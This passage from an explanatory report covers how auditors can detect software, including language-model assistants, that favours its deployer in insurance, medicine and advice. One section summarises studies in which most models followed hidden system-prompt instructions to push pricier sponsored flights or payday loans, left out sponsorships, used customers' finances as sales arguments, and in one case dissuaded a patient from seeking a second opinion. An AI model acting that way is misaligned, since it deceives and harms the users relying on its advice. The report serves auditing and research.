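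Mark Romano, who had worked with Colossus at Allstate, described this kind of manipulation in *Low Ball*, a 2012 report for the Consumer Federation of America. He wrote that an insurer could lower its offers by excluding expensive settlements from the sample or by reducing the software's values directly. The report is an insider's account published by a group that campaigns against insurers' practices, so it is better evidence of what the software allowed than of how often insurers manipulated it.

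State insurance regulators had already examined Allstate's use of Colossus, and in October 2010 the company agreed to pay the participating states $10 million. The regulators found that Allstate had supervised the software inconsistently and had not tuned it uniformly across its regions. They did not find that it had systematically underpaid claims. Allstate also agreed to adopt a consistent method for choosing the claims used in tuning, strengthen its oversight, and tell claimants that it might use the software.

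The examination established that Colossus could produce different recommendations for similar injuries because of a setting that the claimant, and probably the adjuster, could not see. Regulators did not conclude that Allstate had rigged Colossus, though people often cite the settlement as proof that it had. Inconsistent tuning could raise offers in one region and lower them in another.

### Who set the number, and who knew why

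| Tool | Who controlled the key setting | Who could not see the reason for it | What exposed it | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' chart reviews | The insurer | Medicare, which saw only the codes | Whistleblowers | Settlements, but no finding against UnitedHealth |
| Aledade's software | Aledade, according to Singh | Medicare | A former medical director | Nothing yet, and the company denies it |
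| nH Predict | naviHealth for the forecast, managers for the reported 1 percent goal | Patients and their own doctors | Internal documents given to reporters | The tool's role in review dates, which UnitedHealth acknowledges |
| PxDx | Cigna | Patients and their own doctors | Internal documents given to reporters | Automated matching, though Cigna disputes its effect on care |
| Schwab's robo-adviser | Schwab's management | Clients, who saw only the amount of cash | Internal analyses that the SEC obtained | The SEC's findings, which Schwab neither admitted nor denied |
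| Colossus | Allstate | Claimants, and probably many adjusters | Examination by state regulators | Inconsistent tuning, but not systematic underpayment |

Schwab's software comes closest to the definition of a tool that serves its deployer, because the SEC found that revenue had determined one of its settings. The insurers' tools mostly produce more diagnoses and more refusals, as the insurers' incentives would predict, but no court has found that an insurer set one of them to raise its margin.

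The cases also differ in what the professional would know. An adjuster using Colossus could follow its recommendation in good faith, because the bias, if there was one, lay in the sample of settlements. A care coordinator under a 1 percent goal would know what managers wanted, and so would a doctor refusing a claim every second or so. An auditor could therefore investigate nH Predict or PxDx fairly easily by asking those professionals what they understood, but with Colossus the auditor would have to ask for the list of settlements that Allstate left out.

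## Do language-model assistants favour the deployer when told to?

With an assistant built on a language model, the evidence an auditor needs may be one sentence of plain English.

### Instructions the user doesn't see

When a doctor types a question into a hospital's assistant, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, which is a block of standing instructions that the deployer wrote and the doctor doesn't see. The prompt might tell the assistant to keep to clinical topics and to mention the hospital's own imaging centre when a scan could help. The language model writes its reply by continuing this combined text, so the reply depends on the instructions as well as the question.

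As Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user. This is useful, because otherwise any customer could persuade a bank's assistant to abandon its assigned task. It also makes a commercial purpose very easy to add. Changing the label a prediction tool is trained to predict means retraining it, but a deployer can tell a general model to favour the deployer's products by adding a sentence to the system prompt, and can delete that sentence before an inspection.

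### Two flights to Mumbai

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to a request to favour sponsors. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking website, helping a traveller who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. It could recommend a flight at $500 to $699 or a sponsoring airline's flight at $1,200 to $1,500. The system prompt made only a mild request, such as "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of traveller, and chose the sponsors at random so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not affect the result.

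Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the request made no significant difference.

In a second task, the traveller named the cheaper airline and asked to book with it, so the models had no need to recommend a flight. Every model still brought up the sponsored flight in some trials, and on average they didn't mention the sponsorship in 65 percent of those trials, although the prompt hadn't asked them to hide it. The table shows both results for five of the models.

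| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship after raising the flight unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 Opus favoured the sponsor least and disclosed the sponsorship least. It almost never described the sponsored flight as the better one, so the missing disclosures probably did travellers little harm. Grok 4.1 Fast described it that way about 95 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any reply, so a reviewer who checked only for factual errors would have passed every model.

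### The traveller's wealth and the site's commission

The prompts also described the traveller's job, such as neurosurgeon or warehouse worker. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64 percent of the well-off travellers and 49 percent of the poorer ones. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. A gap of this kind has a reasonable basis, since a surgeon will miss the extra money less. To separate the traveller's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures and fitted this equation:

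log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and ordinary flights, *w* is the traveller's wealth and *r* is the site's commission rate. A model's general leaning toward the sponsor is α, while β and γ measure how much the model responds to the traveller's cost and the site's commission. If the sponsored flight costs $1,350 and the ordinary one $600, the extra $750 is 150 percent of the wealth of a traveller with $500, but less than 0.4 percent for one with $200,000.

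Most models favoured the sponsor, and they responded much more consistently to the traveller's wealth than to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-3.5. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 5 percentage points, while raising the traveller's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

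An auditor can measure the effect of a deployer's request to favour sponsors by comparing the same assistant's recommendations with and without the request. Wu and colleagues didn't report this comparison, so they can't say exactly how many of the sponsored recommendations the request caused. An auditor who changed only the commission in the prompt might conclude that the assistant ignores the deployer's margin, even though the margin is why the deployer made the request.

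### What a traveller can do about it

Maier and colleagues reran the flight task on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They then added a request of at most thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the traveller's message.

| Traveller's added request | Sponsored flight recommended, open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
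| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request almost eliminated the effect and is easy to teach, but it works partly because it tells the model to choose by price. For the open-weight models, the instruction to pick the cheapest flight did nearly as well without the table. A doctor can't ask for the cheapest acceptable treatment in the same way, because the choice depends on benefits and risks that a price list doesn't show. A doctor could most easily ask for independent advice, but that request was the least effective.

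The absolute rates in these studies are less certain than the differences between conditions. Another language model classified what each reply recommended, and the rates depended heavily on which model was used as the judge. On the same thousand replies, the baseline rate was 47 percent with GPT-4o and 71 percent with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. With every judge, though, the rate fell sharply after the request for a table.

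Results were worse when the product was harmful. Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, high-cost loans, when "necessary for the user's benefit". The user then described a money problem, such as being unable to buy insulin for a younger brother. Nine of the models suggested the lenders at least 60 percent of the time, and the tenth, Claude 4.5 Opus, did so 0 to 1 percent of the time. In the replication, the open-weight models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200.

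Maier and colleagues argue that better-informed users and price comparison can't protect someone in that position. They may be right, but they tried their four requests only on flights, so nobody knows whether a similar request would help here. Their count also included any reply that named a lender or a payday loan, even as a warning. They checked 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 percent, but with a sample that small, it could be nearly 10 percent. The open-weight rate would still be about 86 percent if it were that high.

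### Were the models only following instructions?

Obedience to the deployer is a fair explanation for much of what Wu and colleagues measured in the first flight task. Developers train assistants to obey, and an assistant that ignored its deployer would be hard to sell. A booking site may also promote its partners, just as a supermarket may put its own brand at eye level. But obedience doesn't explain why the same sentence produced a rate of 83 percent in one model and 28 percent in another, or why models left out the sponsorship without being asked to. Most models also promoted the payday lenders, even though the prompt permitted promotion only where it helped the user.

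Instructions to protect the user were not reliable either. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more, at rates above 90 percent. A deployer therefore can't prove that its assistant puts patients first by citing an instruction in the prompt.

To isolate the effect of the instruction, Jiang and colleagues asked each of 15 models to choose between two options 20 times with no commercial goal, kept the cases where the model had a clear favourite, and then told it to promote the other option. Nine open-weight models promoted that other option in 13.9 percent of replies without the goal and 54.1 percent with it. The three Gemini models did so in 86 to 91 percent of replies when given the goal. GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1 percent of replies under any version of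 the instruction. A developer can evidently build a capable model that declines such instructions, but most of the models tested would follow them.

The models also used what customers disclosed about themselves, although the basic instruction said only to get the customer to choose the option. When a customer said money was tight, the goal made open-weight models more likely to use the customer's finances as a sales argument. This increase was 10.4 percentage points larger than for customers who said money was no issue. In one reply to a version of the instruction that described the goal as company policy, a model talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery.

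If the models were only following instructions, responsibility falls mainly on whoever wrote those instructions, so auditors have reason to request the system prompt. But following instructions does not make the advice any better for the user.

### When stating a purpose is enough

A model may favour its deployer without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would earn a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. The prompt told the model to be objective and said it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

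When profit was about to fall just short of the target, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 percent of the budget, compared with 4.3 percent for those that reported to the auditor. The difference is small and could be due to chance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and three of the eight models showed no significant response to the bonus even when they reported to the chief executive. The result was clearer in a follow-up with four models, where recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the model's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

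Telling a model what a measurement is for can also change the result. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) asked models to measure things like sentiment for use in financial forecasts. When the prompt revealed that the scores would be used to predict stock returns or earnings, the scores shifted toward that goal, although such measures should not depend on their intended use. Even an unintended hint earlier in the conversation could cause this shift.

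The shifted scores predicted better only for dates before the model's training data ended, so the models may have been drawing on outcomes from their training data. A medical coding tool whose prompt mentions reimbursement might also interpret a chart more generously, but its training data wouldn't include the outcome for a new patient. This study is therefore only a reason to test for the problem.

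In medicine, the closest evidence is still the growth hormone case from Yu and colleagues, in which GPT-4's advice changed with its assigned role. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) found that models differ even without an assigned role. Four models advised on two cases drawn from Medicaid notes and rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale of 1 to 5. With no patient preferences stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

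Two cases and self-reported ratings are weak evidence. But if the difference is real, a clinic that earns more from treatment could favour itself through its choice of model, leaving no instruction for an auditor to find. The models' descriptions of their own reasoning wouldn't help the auditor much. All four reported taking the patient's stated preferences into account every time, yet their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

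### Choosing what the assistant reads

Deployers can also influence an assistant through the documents it searches. *The Illusion of Choice*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, planted misleading sources among those documents and used the system prompt to tell the model to slant its presentation of the evidence. It then compared people who made decisions with the assistant's help to AI agents that made the decisions for them.

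Manipulation cut the accuracy of decisions by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. Even after disclosure, only 60 percent of the people who had used the manipulated assistant recognised the manipulation. When shown new evidence, agents corrected their first decision 93 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for people. But agents also wrongly flagged honest assistants as manipulative 48 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for people.

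These effects are large, but they come from an artificial task with two manipulations applied at once. A hospital that ranked its own referral directory first would be doing something much milder.

### Assistants that drug advertising pays for

OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It is free to US health professionals and relies on advertising and venture capital, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. Practice Fusion had a similar business model. OpenEvidence says that more than 40 percent of US physicians use it daily, though DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* notes that no published method explains the figure. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that advertisers pay OpenEvidence $70 to $150 or more per thousand views, compared with $5 to $15 on Facebook or Instagram.

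OpenEvidence says it keeps an "impenetrable separation" between answers and advertisements, and that the two run on unconnected systems. If so, no sponsor's instruction reaches the model, and the flight results don't apply to OpenEvidence. There is no known independent test of this separation. The company also reserves the right to change its advertising policy, dated August 2024, at any time.

Even complete separation would protect only the answer. The policy allows contextual advertising, which companies match to what the reader is viewing, so a doctor could read a neutral answer about a disease beside an advertisement for a drug that treats it. In a viewpoint summarised in Populer's *AI-powered CDS in medicine*, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello warn that advertisements next to relevant clinical questions can influence what doctors do, and call for strict limits on targeting by query.

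OpenAI makes a similar promise about ChatGPT. According to *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US in February 2026 and says that they are labelled, are separate from the answer and do not influence it. Crossman and colleagues are also concerned that a company could bypass the advertising system by flooding the web with favourable articles and reviews, which models might then summarise as if they were a medical consensus. This is an argument rather than a finding, but keeping advertisements apart from answers would not prevent such a campaign.

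### What the developers' rules allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should treat deployers and users. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* names Anthropic, the "operators" who build on its models, and users as the parties whose wishes count. It says that Anthropic may add guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, but that these should never conflict with the constitution. OpenAI's Model Spec sets an explicit order of priority. The early 2025 version, since revised, put OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions (here, the deployer's), then the user's, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

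Under that order, a hospital's instruction to list its own imaging centre first would outweigh a doctor's request for a neutral list, unless one of OpenAI's own rules forbade it. OpenAI's rules therefore determine how far a deployer may go against a user. Anthropic describes more of a balance among the three parties, but it also gives operators a legitimate say in what the user is told. In practice, users may do better than a strict ranking suggests, since the travellers in the replication usually got the cheap flight by asking for it. However, the site had made only a mild request, and assistants might have followed a firmer one despite what the traveller asked for.

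A hospital also has to know which model its vendor uses, because Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models and says that some models built for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it.

### From flights to medicine

The conflict in the flight task was unusually plain because the two flights were similar and one cost about twice as much. Clinical choices are often less clear-cut, which could make a commercial instruction more effective. A model that won't recommend an obviously bad treatment might still favour the more profitable of two reasonable ones, and neither the doctor nor the patient could easily tell. Clemens and Gottlieb found a similar pattern in doctors' own response to fees, which had large effects on elective procedures and hardly any on dialysis.

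Cost may also restrain a model less in medicine. Many models were less likely to recommend the higher fare to poorer travellers, apparently because it would hurt them. An insured patient pays only part of the price of a scan, and the doctor who reads the advice pays none of it, so a model that takes the user's expense into account would have less reason to avoid recommending one.

On the other hand, developers may train models to take more care with health than with air fares, and doctors know more about medicine than most travellers know about airlines. Health was one of the 12 subjects that Jiang and colleagues tested, but their main results combine all 12, so the results don't show whether models behaved better on health.

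Some evidence suggests that people act on slanted advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers built on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) followed patients who consulted a chatbot before seeing a doctor. The chatbot's advice leaned towards less prescribing and more testing. The patients brought this advice into the visit, and their doctors' decisions shifted the same way. Nobody had given the chatbot a commercial goal, and the extra tests may have been worthwhile, but a clinic with its own laboratory would earn more from such advice.

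None of these experiments measured what practising doctors ordered when using an assistant that its deployer had given a commercial instruction. The nearest real case is Practice Fusion's opioid alert, which changed prescribing but did not use a language model.

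## What can claims and outcome data reveal?

Payers and regulators who suspect a tool often can't see its prompts or settings, but they have the bills and sometimes records of what happened to the patients. With enough of both, an auditor can test whether billing codes and care tended toward the options with higher profit margins for the deployer. Each test can also give a suspicious result for an innocent reason, which the auditor has to rule out.

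### When the payment changes

Payers regularly change their prices, so auditors can check whether a tool's advice shifts toward whatever has become more profitable. Suppose Medicare raises the payment for some complication codes but not others. One group of hospitals then starts using a coding tool, and another group does not. The figures below are invented.

| Share of admissions with the code (invented) | Before the tool starts | After | Change in points |
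|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the tool, codes whose payment rose | 10.0% | 16.0% | +6.0 |
| Hospitals with the tool, other codes | 10.0% | 12.0% | +2.0 |
| Hospitals without the tool, codes whose payment rose | 10.0% | 11.5% | +1.5 |
| Hospitals without the tool, other codes | 10.0% | 10.5% | +0.5 |

At hospitals with the tool, the better-paid codes grew by 4 points more than the others. They also grew faster at hospitals without it, by 1 point, perhaps because all hospitals respond somewhat to prices. The difference between those two gaps is the result of the test:

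(6.0 − 2.0) − (1.5 − 0.5) = 3.0 points

That is 300 extra better-paid codes for every 10,000 admissions. With real data, the auditor would estimate the same quantity by regression:

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = β(*Tool*ᵢ × *After*ₜ × *Rose*ⱼ) + *a*ᵢⱼ + *b*ᵢₜ + *c*ⱼₜ + *e*ᵢⱼₜ

*Y* is the share of hospital *i*'s admissions in quarter *t* that have code *j*. The three variables in brackets are each 1 for yes and 0 for no, so their product is 1 only for a better-paid code, at a hospital with the tool, after the tool starts. The product's coefficient, β, is the 3.0 points in the example.

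The next three terms account for other explanations. A hospital whose patients always have more kidney disease has a higher *a* for that code. A tool that records every condition more thoroughly, like the one at the hypothetical Lakeview hospital, raises *b*, which covers all of a hospital's codes in a given quarter. A new coding rule or a bad flu season changes *c*, which covers one code at every hospital. The last term, *e*, is chance variation.

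The test still assumes that, without the tool, the gap between better-paid and other codes would have changed equally in both groups of hospitals. Olden and Møen showed that this assumption is enough, so the two groups don't also need to follow the same trend for each kind of code. An auditor can check whether the gaps moved together in the quarters before the tool started. Adjusting for patients' age and health takes more care. In simulations in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025), simply adding such characteristics to the regression produced large estimated effects when the true effect was zero.

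The most likely innocent cause of a positive β is that the better-paid codes differ from the others in some way besides price. For example, they might describe conditions that software can easily find in laboratory results. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Caron, 2025) analyses this problem using US laws that made insurers cover childbirth. The usual method suggested that employers had passed the cost on to the workers most likely to use the cover, but the evidence weakened once Caron allowed for other differences between those workers and the rest. An auditor could reduce the problem by comparing better-paid codes with others that doctors document in the same way and hospitals used to miss about as often.

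The auditor can also test a tool already in use when prices change, with *After* marking the period under the new prices. Staff have finished their training by then, so the margin is the main change. Gowrisankaran and colleagues used the 2007 payment reform to study electronic records this way. However, this test would miss a tool that learned from old bills and still follows the old prices.

Both versions need claims from many hospitals, the price of each code and the date each hospital started using the tool. They also need price changes for many codes. The payment test by Gowrisankaran and colleagues had almost 200,000 observations but covered only 27 groups of conditions, which helps explain why its result was so imprecise.

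An auditor could use simulated data to find out beforehand how large an effect must be for the test to detect it. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) describes software that simulates the diagnoses of 5,000 Americans aged 65 or over and lets the researcher add a chosen amount of upcoding. The auditor would have to assign these patients to imaginary hospitals, add false codes at some of the hospitals and check whether the regression detected them.

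### Bunching above a threshold

Some payments jump when a measurement crosses a threshold. If the measurement reflects only patients' needs, about as many cases should fall just above the threshold as just below it. An excess of cases on the better-paid side, with a shortage on the other, suggests that someone was aiming for the higher payment.

Until October 2019, for example, Medicare paid nursing facilities more for patients who received at least 500 minutes of therapy a week, and still more for those who received at least 720. According to AJMC, a managed-care journal, reaching a threshold could raise the daily payment by up to 25 percent. The trade publication McKnight's reports that weekly therapy totals peaked at 501 to 550 minutes and at 701 to 750. After Medicare stopped paying by the minute, there was a single peak, at 451 to 500 minutes.

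Recorded values can bunch near a payment threshold without any change in care. In Germany, a newborn's recorded weight could change a hospital's payment by more than €15,000, and recorded weights clustered just below the payment thresholds. But a study of births from 2005 to 2011 found that babies below those thresholds did not receive different care. An auditor therefore needs a second measurement that the deployer doesn't control.

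For an AI scribe, that could be the length of the recording. A new patient's visit qualifies for level four at 45 minutes. If an auditor expects about 100 visits in each five-minute band but finds 60 between 40 and 44 minutes and 140 between 45 and 49, about 40 visits have probably moved from the lower band to the higher one. If the recordings show that those visits did last 45 minutes, the doctors stayed longer, perhaps because the screen displayed a timer. If the recordings are shorter, the billed times are wrong.

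The usual innocent cause of bunching is rounding, since people often write 45 minutes whether or not it pays. Medical guidelines can also use the same cut-off as the payer. In either case, the bunching should have existed before the tool arrived and should stay in place if the payer moves its cut-off. Auditors can't use bunching to check a diagnosis that is simply present or absent, because there is no scale on which cases could bunch.

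### More codes, the same treatment

The insurers' association compared anaemia codes with transfusions because sicker patients should need more treatment. An auditor can also check whether the patients stay in hospital longer or die more often. These checks require claims that show treatment as well as diagnoses, and preferably laboratory results.

Complete coding can produce the same mismatch, because a hospital may have been treating a condition for years without billing for it. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that hospitals with electronic records added complication codes with little change in the length of stays or the number of procedures. That fits complete coding, but false codes would also leave stays unchanged.

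Auditors can learn more by checking whether the newly coded patients received treatment. Suppose that doctors treat 80 of every 1,000 patients for anaemia both before and after a tool starts, while the number with an anaemia code rises from 40 to 80. If almost all of the 80 coded patients were treated, the tool has added codes for cases that the hospital used to treat without coding. If only 40 were treated, the tool has mostly added codes for people whom nobody treated. Some of those people may have mild anaemia that needs no treatment, so auditors should choose conditions that doctors nearly always treat.

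### What the extra patients gained

When a tool increases testing or treatment, the auditor can ask how many of the extra patients benefited. In the earlier example of an alert threshold, treatment was worthwhile for patients with at least a 20 percent chance of having the condition. Suppose that before a clinic had the tool, it treated 1,000 patients a year, of whom 400 turned out to have the condition. With the tool, it treats 1,500 a year, of whom 480 have it.

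The overall yield has fallen from 40 to 32 percent, which is still well above 20. But the extra 500 patients include only 80 with the condition:

(480 − 400)/(1,500 − 1,000) = 16 percent

On average, then, the extra treatment did more harm than good. An auditor who looked only at the overall yield would have missed this.

Even a tool that corrected real undertreatment would lower the yield, because doctors treat the clearest cases first and any expansion reaches less certain ones. A lower yield is a concern if the yield among the extra patients falls below the level at which treatment is worthwhile. People can honestly disagree about that level, so it helps to compare services. If the clinic's tool recommends profitable scans down to a yield of 5 percent but stops recommending an equally useful, unprofitable test at 20 percent, caution is a poor explanation for the difference.

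After the change in October 2019, patients in nursing facilities received about 13 percent fewer minutes of therapy, with little or no effect on outcomes or readmissions, according to McKnight's Senior Living. This suggests that the therapy that facilities cut had been doing patients little good, at least by those measures.

Practice Fusion's opioid alert is closer to a modern advisory tool. In the private insurance data, Li and Zhou found that the alert's effects extended to patients with no recent diagnosis of chronic pain, although most of Purdue's products were approved for prolonged pain. Some of those patients may have had chronic pain that their doctors hadn't coded, so claims alone can't show how many of the prescriptions were inappropriate.

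### The same patient under different payers

A clinic may earn $400 on a scan for a privately insured patient and lose $50 on the same scan for a patient on Medicaid. If the clinic's tool leads to more scans for privately insured patients than for equally ill Medicaid patients, the difference in margin may be the reason. To check, the auditor needs claims from several payers, the rates they pay and enough clinical detail to match patients.

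Patients with different insurance usually differ in other ways too. Those on Medicaid may be sicker, their insurer may require advance approval, and a privately insured patient may pay a larger share of the bill. Comparing patients just before and just after they turn 65, when most Americans move to Medicare, would remove much of the difference in health but not the difference in what patients pay.

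*Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) summarises an experiment in Chinese hospitals, published by Lu in 2014, that separated the patient's costs from the doctor's earnings. Lu varied whether patients had insurance and whether they said they would buy the drugs at the hospital, where the doctor could earn a kickback. Doctors wrote more expensive prescriptions for insured patients, but only when a kickback was available. If they had just been less careful with an insurer's money, insured patients' prescriptions would have been more expensive even without a kickback.

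Comparing patients with different insurance can miss a tool that favours its deployer. If a hospital earns money on most scans and lowers the alert threshold for everyone, patients will receive the same slanted advice whatever their insurance. A difference between payers is therefore evidence of favouritism if it appears only after the tool is introduced and only at clinics that use it, but finding no difference is not evidence that the tool is neutral.

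### Undercover patients

All the tests so far depend on records that the deployer helped to write. An undercover patient gives the auditor a case whose right answer is known in advance. Gottschalk and colleagues sent one healthy-looking man in his twenties to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had slight decay in the enamel between two teeth, but four reference dentists had examined him and agreed that he needed no filling, as the national guidelines also implied. He brought the same X-ray to every visit and asked for a check-up.

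Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28 percent, recommended at least one filling. Together they proposed filling at least 13 different teeth, at an average cost of 535 Swiss francs (about $550). Dentists with time to spare recommended fillings more often. Those who recommended a filling could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the others.

A dentist who misread the X-ray would give the same advice as one who wanted the fee. The reference dentists thought the case left hardly any room for error, but mistakes could not be ruled out. The researchers point out that error alone wouldn't explain why the advice depended on the patient's clothes. When he gave no sign of seeking a second opinion, 38 percent of dentists recommended a filling if he dressed as a student, and 20 percent if he wore an expensive suit. One reference dentist suggested an innocent reason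 for the difference, that dentists might treat a student early because they doubted he would come back for check-ups.

To test a clinical tool, an auditor could send a patient with a mildly sore knee to clinics that use the tool and clinics that don't. A panel of doctors would agree beforehand that the knee needed exercise and no scan. Visiting the same clinics before and after they adopt the tool would be better still. The Swiss study relied on one visit to each dentist, so it could not separate a dentist's habits from the circumstances of the visit.

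Undercover patients are especially well suited to auditing AI scribes because they know what was said during the visit. The auditor can compare the patient's account with the clinic's note and bill, and check whether the note records an examination that never took place. A payer would have to provide an insurance record and a believable medical history for the software to search.

Undercover visits can detect only large effects. An auditor would need about 270 visits to each of two clinic groups to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that one orders needless scans in 28 percent of visits and the other in 18 percent. Detecting a difference between 11 and 10 percent would take almost 15,000 visits to each group, and a sample that large is practical only with claims data. Undercover visits also work badly for tools that withhold care. Gottschalk and colleagues did not test for undertreatment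 because that would have meant leaving a patient without necessary treatment during the study.

### The tool, the training and the managers

If codes rise after a hospital installs a tool, other changes at the hospital may be the cause. The hospital probably trained its doctors in documentation in the same month, and managers who paid for the software may have set revenue targets to justify the cost. At HMA, the software's recommendations came with scorecards, threats and bonuses. Gowrisankaran and colleagues warn that hospitals may make other upgrades when they invest in software, and that these could attract different patients. The tests above detect the combined effect of the tool and these other changes.

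A randomised rollout could separate the parts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hospital group randomly divides 40 clinics into four sets of ten.

| What the clinics receive | Rise in better-paid codes, relative to other codes |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor training | 0 points |
| Training only | 3 points |
| Tool only | 1 point |
| Both | 6 points |

The tool adds only 1 point by itself but 3 points in clinics that also receive the training. An auditor who saw only clinics with both the tool and the training might blame the software for all 6 points. The group could test revenue targets in the same way.

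Hospital groups more often introduce software in stages, for practical reasons. Staging rules out events that affect every site at once as explanations, but it separates the tool's effect from the training's only if the two start on different dates. It also complicates the regression. Pooling all the sites still waiting for the tool into one comparison group can bias the estimate when the mix of affected and unaffected cases differs between the waiting groups. When Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant’Anna simulated a staged programme whose true effect was +10, pooling gave a negative estimate every time. Comparing the sites that have the tool with each waiting group separately, then combining the results, avoids this error.

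If the rollout is over, the vendor's version log may help. If the vendor added a kidney stone prompt one night in March, and kidney stone codes jumped that week at hospitals that had trained their staff at different times, the prompt is the likely cause. Switching a prompt off is a less reliable test. Doctors went on prescribing more long-acting opioids after Practice Fusion removed its alert, so a tool may still be responsible for codes that stay high after a prompt is removed.

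Even a perfect experiment would show only what the tool did, not why the vendor designed it that way. A vendor might have added the kidney stone prompt to raise revenue or because doctors kept overlooking kidney stones, and the bills would look the same in either case.

### Why a clean chart audit proves little

Chart audits catch codes that the chart doesn't support, but AI tools now write part of the chart. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added unconfirmed diagnoses to patients' notes, then had language models summarise the notes. The models carried some of these diagnoses into their summaries, almost always still labelled as possible. Scores for overall document quality did not reveal the problem. Auditors who grade whole notes could also miss it, so they would have to trace each diagnosis back to the test or examination that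 first supported it.

The hypothetical Riverside hospital, whose software adds only accurate codes that increase payment, would pass even that audit. The evidence against Riverside is the accurate codes missing from its bills, and a reviewer who starts from a bill can check only the codes on it.

To find missing codes, the reviewer has to take a random sample of charts and list every condition without seeing the bill. Suppose the reviewer finds 100 diabetes patients and 100 bypass patients whose charts clearly document kidney stones. If Riverside coded the stones for 95 of the diabetes patients and 55 of the bypass patients, its software or its staff searched harder where the code raised the payment. Surgeons' thinner notes can't explain the gap, because all 200 charts mention the stones. Coders who were short of time might have skipped codes that didn't affect the payment, so the auditor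 would still need to find out whether the software had suggested the 45 codes missing for the bypass patients.

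## What can tests of the tool itself reveal?

The 45 missing codes would be easier to explain if the auditor could run Riverside's software. The auditor would give it the same 45 bypass charts and see whether it suggested kidney stones. If it did, the coders had ignored the suggestion. If it didn't, the auditor could copy the sentences about stones into diabetes charts and see whether the software suggested kidney stones there.

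Tests like this require only a way to send cases to the tool as the hospital has configured it. They also avoid a basic problem with claims data, where no two real patients are alike.

### One patient, two payers

In a hypothetical test, an auditor writes two versions of a case about a 50-year-old man with a sore knee. In one, he has private insurance and the clinic would earn $400 on a scan. In the other, he has Medicaid and the clinic would lose $50. His symptoms and his share of the cost are the same in both. The auditor repeats this with 1,000 different patients.

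| Tool's advice on the two copies | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same | 910 |
| Scan only when the clinic would earn more | 60 |
| Scan only when the clinic would earn less | 30 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the 90 pairs in which the advice changed. If the payer made no difference, chance would split those pairs about evenly. The test statistic is

(60 − 30)²/(60 + 30) = 900/90 = 10

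A neutral tool would produce a split this uneven only about twice in 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002). The net effect is 30 extra scans per 1,000 patients, or 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.1 to 4.9. Undercover patients would have to make thousands of visits to detect an effect that small.

With 100 pairs, a split of 6 to 3 would give the same 3-point difference, but a test statistic of only 1 (p ≈ 0.32). Running the same 100 cases ten times wouldn't fix this, because the repeats are not new patients.

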